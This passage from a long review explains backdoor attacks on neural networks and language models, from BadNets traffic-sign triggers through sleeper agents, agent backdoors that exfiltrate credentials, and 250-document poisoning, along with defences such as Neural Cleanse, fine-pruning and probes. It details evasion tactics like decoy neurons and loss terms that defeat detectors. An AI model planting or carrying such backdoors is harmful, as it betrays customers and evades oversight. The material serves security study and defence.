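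Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs fell in all three networks, by 5.4 points with the yellow square, 12 with the bomb and 3.6 with the flower, though the averages don't show this. It probably fell because many pictures of stop signs had been put in the speed-limit category during training. A customer that set a separate accuracy threshold for each category would have had a better chance of rejecting these networks, but it would not have learned why accuracy on speed-limit signs was low.

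Gu and colleagues also trained an untargeted version, in which a triggered sign gets a random wrong label. With the yellow square as the trigger, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 1.3%. Random guessing among three categories would be right about a third of the time, so the network must still recognise most of the signs to avoid the correct label so consistently. The same sticker lowered an honestly trained network's accuracy only from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because it covers part of the sign, so the backdoor caused nearly all of the drop. But this attack was easier to notice, because accuracy on clean signs was 86.4%, 3.6 points below the honestly trained network, which the paper calls "only marginally lower".

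To see whether the attack would work outside the dataset, the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the stop sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The photograph became the best-known part of the work. It shows that a backdoor trained on digitally pasted squares can respond to a real piece of paper, but it is little evidence of how often such a trigger would make a car run a stop sign. It is a single picture, and the 95% is the probability that the network assigned to its answer, not a success rate over many attempts. A moving car's camera would also capture the sign from many distances and angles, and other systems on board might detect a problem.

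### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

The researchers found no first-layer filters devoted to the trigger in the traffic-sign networks. They thought this was partly because signs, and therefore the stickers on them, appear in many sizes and at many angles. The network may detect the trigger over several layers, as it does other complicated shapes.

BadNets compares the average outputs of the last convolutional layer on clean images with those on images containing the trigger. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger barely affected the rest.

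Based on this finding, Gu and colleagues proposed looking for backdoors by inspecting parts of a network that stay inactive throughout validation. An attacker could also use the finding to strengthen the attack, because anyone who knows the trigger can easily identify the neurons that carry the backdoor.

### A backdoor that survives retraining

The last experiment concerns partial outsourcing. An attacker publishes the backdoored network for US signs, and a customer downloads it to build a classifier for Swedish signs. The customer keeps the convolutional layers, gives the network five output categories instead of three, and retrains the last three layers from scratch on Swedish images that contain no trigger.

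The attacker can't choose the new network's answers, because the customer has replaced the layers that turn features into categories. The attacker can only hope that the trigger will cause errors. Interpreting the results depends heavily on comparing them with those of a network without the backdoor, retrained the same way.

| Swedish classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
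| From an honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The backdoored version did slightly better than the honest one on clean images, so a validation test would not reveal the backdoor. On triggered images it did 8.6 percentage points worse. The neurons that had detected the sticker on US signs also responded to it on Swedish ones. Part of the remaining loss of accuracy was unrelated to the backdoor. On Swedish warning signs, for example, the sticker alone lowered the honest network's accuracy from 68.1% to 50.8%.

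The 8.6-point effect is real but modest, and Gu and colleagues give one figure per network, without a range over repeated runs. The average 25% drop in accuracy that they attribute to the trigger in the abstract comes from a stronger version of the attack.

Before publishing the US network, the attacker multiplies the weights going into the three groups of trigger neurons by a factor k. The 2019 journal version also multiplies their biases. A neuron in this layer outputs max(0, w·x + b), and for any positive k,

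max(0, k(w·x + b)) = k · max(0, w·x + b)

This change multiplies the neuron's output by k when the trigger activates it, but leaves the output at zero on clean images where it was already zero. Retraining on clean images can't easily undo this. Training changes each weight in proportion to the signal passing through it, so the new weights attached to a neuron that outputs zero stay close to their random starting values. When the trigger appears, a large signal passes through these nearly random weights and corrupts the answer. This would also explain why the attacker can cause errors but not choose them.

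| Amplification k | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | Gap to the honest network, clean | Gap to the honest network, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 74.9% | 61.6% | +2.2 | −8.6 |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | −1.4 | −20.5 |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | −4.4 | −25.1 |
| 30 | 65.3% | 40.5% | −7.4 | −29.7 |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | −10.3 | −35.9 |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | −13.3 | −39.4 |

The 25% in the abstract matches the result at k = 20, where accuracy with the trigger is 45.1%, compared with 70.2% for the honest network. The workshop version's abstract also gives 25%, and that version reports transfer results only for amplified networks, so the figure refers to amplification there too. *BadNets* reports a 3% drop in clean accuracy, but its figures show the network at k = 20 scoring 4.4 points below the honest one.

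Clean accuracy falls as k rises, so the trigger neurons must respond a little to clean images. The attacker therefore has to choose between a stronger backdoor and one that is harder to notice. At k = 10, clean accuracy is only 1.4 points lower than that of an honestly trained network, which a customer would probably accept. At k = 100 it is 13.3 points lower, and the customer might well download a different model.

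### How developers downloaded models

A transfer attack works only if somebody downloads the backdoored model, so Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then one of the most popular sources of pre-trained networks. It was a wiki page with links to 39 models, or 44 by the time of the journal version. Each link typically led to a short description on GitHub, which gave the address of the weights and was supposed to include their hash.

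Anyone who could edit the wiki could add a backdoored model with a valid hash or redirect an existing link. Someone who broke into the server storing the weights could replace them. If the download used an unencrypted connection, an attacker on the network could swap the file in transit.

A published hash would reveal the last two kinds of substitution, but only if users checked it. According to the journal version, 20 of the 27 descriptions had no hash. For one popular model, Network in Network, the published hash didn't match the file. The researchers suspected that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. The model had 63 stars and 25 comments, but no comment mentioned the mismatch, which suggests that few people were checking.

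Caffe supplied a download script that checked hashes correctly, but the script failed on 22 of the 27 models, so most users probably downloaded the files by hand. Keras, another popular framework, listed a hash for every model, but a bug stopped its download function from comparing the hash with the file. The researchers replaced a hash with zeros, and Keras loaded the model anyway. They reported the bug to the developers.

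Gu and colleagues recommended that repositories adopt digital signatures, as software distributors already had. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), Hugging Face has since introduced model signing and automatic scanning, but few publishers use them, and the platforms have no common standard for checking that a model is intact. A signature, like a hash, also doesn't protect users if the publisher is the attacker.

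### How realistic is a malicious provider?

Many readers of *BadNets* accepted its experiments but doubted its attack scenario. Colyer thought the risk from outsourced training seemed low in practice, since the provider would normally be Google, Amazon or Microsoft, and considered a bad model from a public repository more likely. This is awkward for the paper because its results are weakest for the transfer attack, which relies on such a model.

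Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, went further and called the malicious provider "unrealistic", arguing that outsourced training is rare and that a provider that planted backdoors would irreparably harm its reputation. They preferred to study attackers who contribute a few bad examples to a shared dataset. *Mithridates* (2023) similarly assumes that training happens on the developer's own machines or at a trusted service, and treats untrusted training data as the threat.

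Dawson and colleagues' claim that outsourcing is rare no longer holds, since customers have tuned hundreds of thousands of models at OpenAI. They may have meant only companies that outsource all of their training, which is probably still unusual. But the BadNets procedure only requires the provider to choose which examples the model sees and which weights the customer gets, and a fine-tuning service does both.

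The argument from reputation is better. Grosse and colleagues point out that attackers weigh costs against benefits like anyone else. If G is the gain from an attack, q the chance of getting caught and C the cost of getting caught, then the attack is worthwhile only if

G > q × C

If exposure would cost a large cloud company $10 billion in lost business, an attack would have to bring in more than $100 million to be worthwhile, even if q is just 1%. It is hard to think of a customer's model worth that much to sabotage. Dawson and colleagues are surely right about a company of this size acting as a matter of policy.

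However, the calculation is different for a rogue employee or an intruder. An employee who takes a bribe doesn't pay the $10 billion. Jin and colleagues give the example of a malicious employee who adds a backdoor, and the intern ByteDance dismissed had sabotaged training, though not with a backdoor. An intruder has no reputation to lose, and providers do get hacked, as Greig reported of Fireworks AI. Nothing published about those breaches suggests that the intruders altered a customer's model.

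Smaller providers also have less to lose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) notes that customers outsource training to small companies as well as to Amazon and Microsoft. In its hypothetical example, a bank hires a provider to train a model that decides on loans. With a backdoor, the provider could get any applicant's loan approved by making tiny changes to the applicant's details. A dishonest firm could sell that service to applicants for years, which gives it a much clearer motive than anyone has for making a model misread digits.

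Reputation also deters only providers who expect to get caught. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* points out that a malicious provider will want tampering that nobody can detect, because detection may have consequences. A BadNet passes the only test that the customer runs in Gu and colleagues' scenario, so q depends on whether the customer does anything more.

Another criticism of backdoor research comes from a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. Grosse and colleagues concluded from it that the threat models in the research literature do apply in practice, but often assume access to an unrealistic share of the training data. An outsider would struggle to slip 6,000 images into a dataset of 60,000, but a provider already has the whole dataset and can add as many examples as it likes, which makes it a more plausible attacker than most. Nearly half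 of the respondents also said they fine-tuned models from third parties, which gives some support to Colyer's view.

Researchers still use the outsourcing scenario. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) includes it among its "realistic deployment scenarios", with a customer who has clean data but not enough computing power. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) assumes that any one provider might be malicious, but that the customer can choose among several and some of them are honest.

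As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a commercial provider inserting a backdoor into a customer's model. Companies have published only research on the subject. For example, *Trained to betray*, published by Microsoft security researchers in November 2026, describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints could lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's machine (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026).

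The absence of reported cases is some evidence that training companies do not routinely sabotage models. They have had very many customers since 2017, and routine sabotage would require many engineers to stay silent. The absence is much weaker evidence that no single employee or intruder has tampered with one model, because a customer who checked only the model's accuracy would have had no reason to complain.

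## How far a trainer's power to insert backdoors reaches

The BadNets procedure uses only some of a trainer's powers. Gu and colleagues added mislabelled images to the training set, and anyone who can add examples to a dataset can try the same thing. A provider that runs the training also chooses the loss function, the order of the training examples, the random numbers used in the run and the weights delivered to the customer.

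| Power | Someone who can only poison data | Supplier of training code | Provider that trains the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add mislabelled examples | A limited number | Yes, while the code runs | Any number |
| Change the loss function | No | Yes | Yes |
| Choose the order and the random numbers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the finished weights | No | Yes, without seeing the result | Yes |
| Test the backdoor and try again | No | No | Yes |

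Much of the early work on these extra powers dates from 2019 to 2021, and most of the experiments used image classifiers. Later researchers applied some of these ideas to language models.

### Weights edited by hand

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) kept the BadNets scenario but inserted backdoors by directly changing the weights of honestly trained image classifiers, instead of poisoning their training.

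The researchers first switched off neurons one at a time, using about 100 sample images, to find those the network could lose without becoming less accurate. Among these, they picked the neurons whose outputs changed most when an image contained the trigger. They then raised the weights leading into those neurons until their outputs for clean and triggered images hardly overlapped, and strengthened their connections to the category the attacker wanted. In convolutional networks, they also replaced a few filters with copies of the trigger pattern.

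They also adjusted the biases so that the chosen neurons stayed near zero on clean images. As with the amplified BadNets, retraining on clean images then barely changes the weights attached to those neurons.

On four datasets of digits, objects and faces, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time, and accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. Five more passes of training on clean data lowered the success rate by up to about 11 points, compared with 16 for backdoors made by poisoning. On the two harder datasets, however, Hong and colleagues had to adjust the trigger's pattern to suit the network, so an attacker in that position can't freely choose an everyday object, such as a yellow Post-it note, as the trigger.

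The editing took a few minutes for small networks and an hour for the face recogniser. It needed 50 to 250 sample images, which didn't have to come from the customer's training set. A provider could therefore run the job as ordered, keep genuine records of it, and edit the weights afterwards. Checking the dataset and the training log would not expose the change unless the customer could also link the log to the delivered weights.

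### Clean data in a malicious order

A trainer can also insert a backdoor using only the customer's own, correctly labelled examples. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, relied on the fact that a training step depends on a batch of examples only through its gradient. Suppose P is a batch of images with the trigger and the attacker's labels. Training on P would change the weights Θ to

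Θ′ = Θ − η∇L(P; Θ)

where η is the step size. The attacker never trains on P. Instead, it looks through the genuine data for a clean batch C with nearly the same gradient,

∇L(C; Θ) ≈ ∇L(P; Θ)

and trains on that, which moves the weights almost as P would have. Shumailov and colleagues found such batches by drawing 300 at random and keeping the closest match.

In a test of this attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with ten categories, an attacker with access to the network's weights, which a provider always has, could use a flag-like pattern to produce the chosen category on 91% of images. Ordinary poisoning achieved over 99%. Accuracy on clean images was 78.5%, about one percentage point below honest training. An attacker who couldn't see the weights and had to train a stand-in network reached at most 68%.

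The method is much less reliable than poisoning. Its 91% success rate varied widely with the target category (a standard deviation of 13 points), and a trigger made of nine white lines worked only 34% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. Both triggers altered roughly 30% of the image, so they were far more conspicuous than BadNets' single pixel.

The result still matters for audits because every image belongs to the customer and every label is correct, even though some images appear too often and others may not appear at all. To notice the manipulation, the customer would need to know which examples went into each training step and how the provider chose them. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness used to select batches came from. Random numbers also set a network's starting weights, and cryptographers have proved that tampering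 with a trainer's randomness can hide a backdoor.

### A changed objective

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, altered only the code that computes the loss. Their attacker never sees the data or the finished model. As training runs, the code makes triggered copies of the customer's examples, gives them new labels and computes

loss = α₀ × (loss on the customer's task) + α₁ × (loss on the attacker's task)

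If α₁ is too small, the network doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the network performs poorly on its main task. The code therefore recalculates the two coefficients during training from the gradients of the main and backdoor tasks.

| Customer's task | Attacker's task | Accuracy without and with the backdoor | Success on the attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects in photographs | Label any image with a nine-pixel pattern "hen" | 65.3%, 65.3% | 99% |
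| Read two-digit numbers | Add or multiply the digits instead | 95.8%, 96.0% | 95% |
| Count the faces in a photograph | Identify four particular people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 62% |
| Judge whether a film review is positive | Call any review that names Ed Wood positive | 91.4%, 91.3% | 98% |

The face counter harms the people in the photographs more than the customer. A shop could install it to count visitors, and someone who sees only the published counts could tell whether one of the four people was there. The film-review backdoor works without anyone tampering with the input, because ordinary reviewers mention the director without knowing that the name is a trigger.

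Someone with enough poisoned examples could probably teach a network most of these tasks too, since adding triggered examples to a dataset also adds terms to the loss. A trainer gains more from adding loss terms that labelled examples cannot express. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov included an optional term that lowers the loss when the network evades a particular defence. Other researchers have used such terms to control what a model does after someone else retrains it.

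### Backdoors that survive transfer learning

In the BadNets test on Swedish signs, the attacker could cause errors in a retrained network but couldn't choose which ones. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced latent backdoors, which let the attacker choose the errors too.

Suppose the attacker publishes a network that recognises celebrities and expects some company to adapt it to recognise employees, including one whose photographs the attacker has. The attacker temporarily adds this person as a category and trains the network to minimise

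L(F(x), z) + λ · D(F_K(x̃), φ)

F_K(x̃) is layer K's output for a face with the trigger, φ is its typical output for the target person, and D measures the difference between them. The trigger therefore makes layer K's output for any face resemble its output for the target. The attacker then restores the original output layer, which has no category for this person, and releases the model. The company completes the backdoor when it adds the target employee as a category and trains the last layers.

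| Retrained task | Attack success | Accuracy from the backdoored model | Accuracy from a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| US traffic signs | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

These attacks used at most 50 images of the target. With one image, the average success rate ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces. The face recogniser lost 5.6 points of accuracy, although Yao and colleagues describe accuracy as comparable to that of clean models. A customer who had tried both base models would probably have preferred the clean one.

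The attack depends on the customer not retraining the early layers. That was a reasonable assumption in 2019, when the publisher of a model usually said which layers to freeze and tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested retraining only the last layer. Of the four defences that Yao and colleagues tried, only retraining more layers disrupted the backdoor, and it sometimes reduced accuracy. Fine-tuning a language model usually changes what most of its layers compute, so its supplier can't rely on the early layers staying unchanged.

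### What later training removes from a language model

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) was an influential early test of whether backdoors in language models survive safety training. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave on a trigger, for example by writing code with security flaws. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which targets the unsafe behaviour directly. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour more effectively.

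Results from newer experiments are more mixed. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied programming agents, which are language models that read and edit code and run commands. Some companies build commercial models by further training another company's model. Cursor, for instance, built Composer 2 on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, using further pretraining, a short round of fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning.

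In the experiments, a supplier releases a model with a backdoor. When a certain comment appears in the code, the agent tries to send a file of credentials to the attacker. The customer, who knows nothing of this, fine-tunes the model on 5,000 clean records of programming work and then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for fixing software bugs. The trigger worked on all 100 test inputs before the customer's training. Afterwards it worked on far fewer:

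| Model size, in weights | Kind of backdoor | Success after fine-tuning | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Strengthened | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Strengthened | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Strengthened | 37% | 36% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely reduced what remained. A success rate of 8% can still be dangerous. If an attacker plants the comment in ten places and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 57% (1 − 0.92¹⁰).

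The strengthened versions rest on an analysis of why fine-tuning erodes a backdoor. Write B for the loss on the attacker's task, g_B for its gradient and g_C for the gradient of the customer's task. One small step of the customer's training changes B to approximately

B − η g_B · g_C

The customer's training weakens the backdoor if the product g_B · g_C is negative and hardly changes it if the product is near zero. Before releasing the model, the supplier can train it further so that the backdoor starts out stronger and conflicts less with the customer's likely training. The attacker studied by Zhan and colleagues knew the customer's field but had none of the customer's data.

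The 30-billion-weight results are weaker evidence of a practical threat than they look. The original model solved 33.7% of the programming tasks in a standard benchmark, but the ordinary backdoored version solved 6.7% and the strengthened one 5.3%, and the customer's training didn't restore the lost performance. A customer who ran that benchmark before choosing a base model would have rejected both. The 7-billion-weight model is more worrying because its ordinary and strengthened versions both ended up solving 9% of the tasks, so the benchmark couldn't reveal the stronger backdoor.

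Fine-tuning on an unrelated task can also leave a backdoor partly intact. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input triggers a model to reveal its system prompt, the instructions a business gives the model before users interact with it. After the model was fine-tuned on news classification, the trigger still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base.

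Training designed to remove backdoors does better. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a method for customers who don't know the trigger. The customer installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. Across 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, installing the new backdoor erased the old one about 56% of the time. In the other experiments, the old trigger still had some effect, and sometimes it set off the customer's planted action instead of the attacker's. Training the model to ignore the new trigger then brought the old backdoor's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

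This is encouraging for customers who hold the weights, but Huang and colleagues tested one fairly small model, with backdoors that nobody had strengthened against later training. When a model contained several backdoors, installing the new one erased only about 36% of them.

### Models that misbehave only after fine-tuning

In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) made the customer's fine-tuning trigger the bad behaviour. They train the model to misbehave after 50 simulated steps of fine-tuning, while another term in the objective keeps the released version behaving normally. This isn't a backdoor in the usual sense, because it needs no signal in the input. Tests of the released version find almost no bad behaviour because fine-tuning hasn't yet activated it.

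In one experiment, the behaviour planted in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, was to mention a product in its answers. The model did so in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning, 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, and 47.2% after fine-tuning on programming examples. Fine-tuning on a general set of instructions raised the figure to only 0.6%. The attack also lowered the model's scores on most standard tests, from 76.3% to 66.5% on one set of science questions.

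In another experiment, fine-tuning made the attacked model more likely to comply with harmful requests, which can also happen with clean models. After training on programming examples, a clean Llama model with 3 billion weights complied with 42.7% of harmful requests, compared with 89.9% for the attacked model. A customer who saw the higher figure might well blame its own dataset.

### The 250-document result

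Earlier studies expressed the amount of poisoned data needed to attack a large language model as a share of its training data, such as 0.1%. Needing a fixed share would make large models very hard for an outsider to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share. The work was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

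The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each made up of some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a stretch of random tokens. The backdoor was meant to be harmless, making the model write gibberish after the trigger. They also tried more and less clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran each set-up three times, which brought the total to 72 models.

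The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the poisoned models showed increases of more than 200.

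For the largest model, 250 documents made up 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. If the attack had required 0.1% of the tokens, it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. A person could plausibly publish 250 web pages, though that wouldn't guarantee that they ended up in a particular company's training set.

The study has limits. A model with 13 billion weights is small by 2026 standards, and writing gibberish is much simpler than stealing credentials in one particular situation. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors were more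 likely to persist in larger models, but hadn't inserted theirs during pretraining.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. The backdoor's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, where, like any other customer, they could only upload data.

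A provider that controls the same stage of training can insert any backdoor that an outsider can insert with 250 documents, at least as easily. The attacker in the study writes some examples in advance and has no further influence, while a provider can also add thousands more, repeat them, change the loss, check whether the trigger works and train again if it doesn't. A company that only fine-tunes doesn't control pretraining, so the Llama and GPT-3.5 experiments are the closer comparison for most commercial services.

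### Backdoors added during commercial fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues list backdoors and biases among the things that a closed fine-tuning provider could add without the customer's knowledge. As of early December 2026, however, there appears to be no published experiment in which researchers act as such a provider and backdoor a current model while fine-tuning it for a customer. Zhan and colleagues' work is fairly close, but their attacker supplies the base model and has no part in the fine-tuning.

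A closed provider would have an easier job than that attacker. It holds the customer's examples, so it doesn't have to guess how fine-tuning will change the weights. Its backdoor also doesn't need to survive retraining by the customer, because the customer doesn't have the weights and any further tuning takes place on the provider's machines.

The provider may not need to change the weights to insert a backdoor. Jin and colleagues point out that a provider can fine-tune honestly and still cheat when it runs the model. An ordinary program could check each request for the trigger and replace the model's answer when it finds one. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) builds an attack of this kind for outsourced training, with a program beside an image classifier that changes the answer when the image contains a valid digital signature. A customer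 could see the extra program if they received the complete model, but not if they could only send requests.

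## Searching a delivered model for a backdoor

How thoroughly a customer can search for a backdoor depends on what the provider hands over.

| What the customer has | Typical case | What it can try |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and clean examples | Rented machines, managed training jobs, most contractors | Compute a likely trigger, remove suspicious neurons and retrain, or compare activations |
| Weights alone | A downloaded model with secret training data | Look for statistical oddities in the weights, or make the model repeat what it memorised |
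| An interface alone | A closed fine-tuning service | Send inputs and study the answers |

A customer of a closed service still has its own clean examples, but most detection methods need the weights too.

### Why a validation set can't settle the matter

Any customer can test a model on ordinary examples, but ordinary examples almost never contain the trigger. If a share r of ordinary inputs happens to contain it, the chance that a validation set of n inputs includes at least one is

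1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), an early paper on detecting backdoors, tests several networks, including one that classifies German traffic signs. That network's trigger is a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the bottom right corner of the image, and the test set has about 12,600 photographs. If pixel values were random and independent, and a pixel counted as white when its red, green and blue values were all in the top eighth of the range, the probability r that a photograph contained the trigger by chance would be (1/8)⁴⁸, or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

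Neighbouring pixels in real photographs resemble each other, so white corners are much more common than they would be if pixels were independent. But even if one photograph in a million contained the trigger, the chance of finding one in the test set would be only about 1.3%. The customer would need three million photographs for a 95% chance.

Even then, the customer probably wouldn't notice one more error. The backdoored network classifies 96.5% of clean photographs correctly, so it already misclassifies about 440 of the 12,600. A larger validation set would measure clean accuracy more precisely, but the backdoor barely affects it.

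### Reconstructing the trigger

Wang and colleagues' method computes a trigger instead of waiting for one to appear in an input. Getting a classifier to label every picture as a speed-limit sign normally takes a large change to the pictures, but a small patch is enough if the model has a backdoor leading to that class.

A candidate trigger has a colour pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern covers, from 0 to 1. Applying it to an image x gives

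x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class t, the customer leaves the weights alone and searches for the m and Δ that minimise the following, over a set of clean images:

L(F(x′), t) + λ · |m|

The first term is small when the patch makes the model classify images as t. The second is small when the patch covers few pixels, since |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The search adjusts λ so that the model classifies more than 99% of the patched images as t.

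The customer then has one patch per class and looks for a patch that is abnormally small. The test uses the median size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Suppose the patches for ten classes cover 12, 48, 52, 55, 58, 60, 63, 66, 70 and 75 pixels. The median is 59 and the MAD is 7, so the smallest patch has an index of 47 / 10.4, or about 4.5. The next smallest has an index of 1.1. Wang and colleagues treat a class as infected if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

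Neural Cleanse tested six backdoored networks, four made with the BadNets procedure and two with another attack. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean versions were all below 2. In the digit network, the recovered patch covered 12 pixels in the same corner as the original 16-pixel trigger. The method also wrongly flagged 23 classes in one face recogniser and one class in another. Checking all 1,283 classes in the first recogniser took 5.2 hours on one GPU, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut.

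The recovered patch can also help remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues stamped it on some clean images, kept the correct labels and retrained each network for one pass. This cut the attack success rate to 6.7% or less in all six networks. Retraining on clean images alone left the four BadNets backdoors working at least 93% of the time.

An attacker who knows about the test can evade it in several ways. On traffic signs, the test failed when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32 image, or when more than eight of the 43 classes had their own triggers. The all-to-all attack in *BadNets* has no single target class, so no class should stand out. An attack that only makes the model misread 1s as 5s can also escape detection, because its trigger need not work on other digits. Wang and colleagues suggest searching every pair of source and target classes in such cases, but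 for the 43 traffic-sign classes this increases the number of searches from 43 to 1,806.

The trigger may be something other than a patch, such as a change of image style. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods of this kind assume a fixed pattern and fail to detect such triggers. A provider could also train the network to pass the test by adding an evasion term like Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's to the loss.

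### Removing idle neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), from the BadNets group, describes a method meant to disable backdoors without finding the trigger. It builds on the discovery that a BadNet has neurons that respond only to the trigger. The customer runs clean validation images through the network, records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images falls below a chosen level.

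The first neurons removed usually contribute to neither the customer's task nor the backdoor. The next ones carry the backdoor, and later ones are needed for the customer's task. When Liu and colleagues stopped removing neurons at a 4% loss of accuracy, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% on a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% on a speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% on a traffic-sign detector.

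They then worked out how an attacker would respond:

1. Train an honest network.
2. Remove the neurons that are idle on clean data.
3. Retrain the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the backdoor has to share neurons with the normal task.
4. Put the removed neurons back, with lower biases to keep them idle.

The restored neurons act as decoys. A customer who prunes the network removes them first and leaves the backdoor intact. On the speech recogniser, reducing the attack success rate to 13% now lowered clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

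Fine-pruning adds a short round of retraining on clean data after pruning. Pruning removes the backdoor's neurons if they are separate from those used for the normal task. If the backdoor shares neurons with the normal task, clean images activate them, so retraining changes their weights. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack and defence | Faces | Speech | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
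| Ordinary attack, no defence | 100 | 77 | 99.1 |
| Ordinary attack, retraining only | 0 | 43.5 | 92.1 |
| Ordinary attack, fine-pruning | 0 | 2 | 28.8 |
| Pruning-aware attack, no defence | 99.8 | 78 | 89.9 |
| Pruning-aware attack, retraining only | 0 | 52 | 41.9 |
| Pruning-aware attack, fine-pruning | 0 | 0 | 36.6 |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points and took minutes, while training such a network from scratch can take days. The traffic-sign results look worse partly because that attack was untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a successful attack.

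Liu and colleagues acknowledged that fine-pruning might not be a final defense. Retraining starts from weights that the attacker chose, and they couldn't rule out weights from which retraining would reach a nearby solution that still contained the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues' strengthened language-model backdoors suggest that this worry was justified. Wang and colleagues also found that fine-pruning quickly damaged their traffic-sign network. Because the method never identifies a trigger, a customer who uses it doesn't learn whether the provider cheated.

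### Reading internal activations

An activation is a neuron's output for a particular input. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) grouped training examples by the activations they produced, so that poisoned examples would form a separate cluster. This method suits a developer that suspects its own dataset has been poisoned, but it doesn't help the customer in *BadNets*, because the stamped images never leave the provider's machines.

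Researchers who study language models often use linear probes. They run two sets of prompts through the model and record the activations h at one layer, after the last token. The probe is the direction from one average to the other:

u = average h for the first set − average h for the second set

The score of a new input is the product h · u, which is high when its activations resemble those of the first set.

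In 2024 Anthropic researchers tested a probe on the company's sleeper agents. The prompts used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probe still identified the inputs on which the model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

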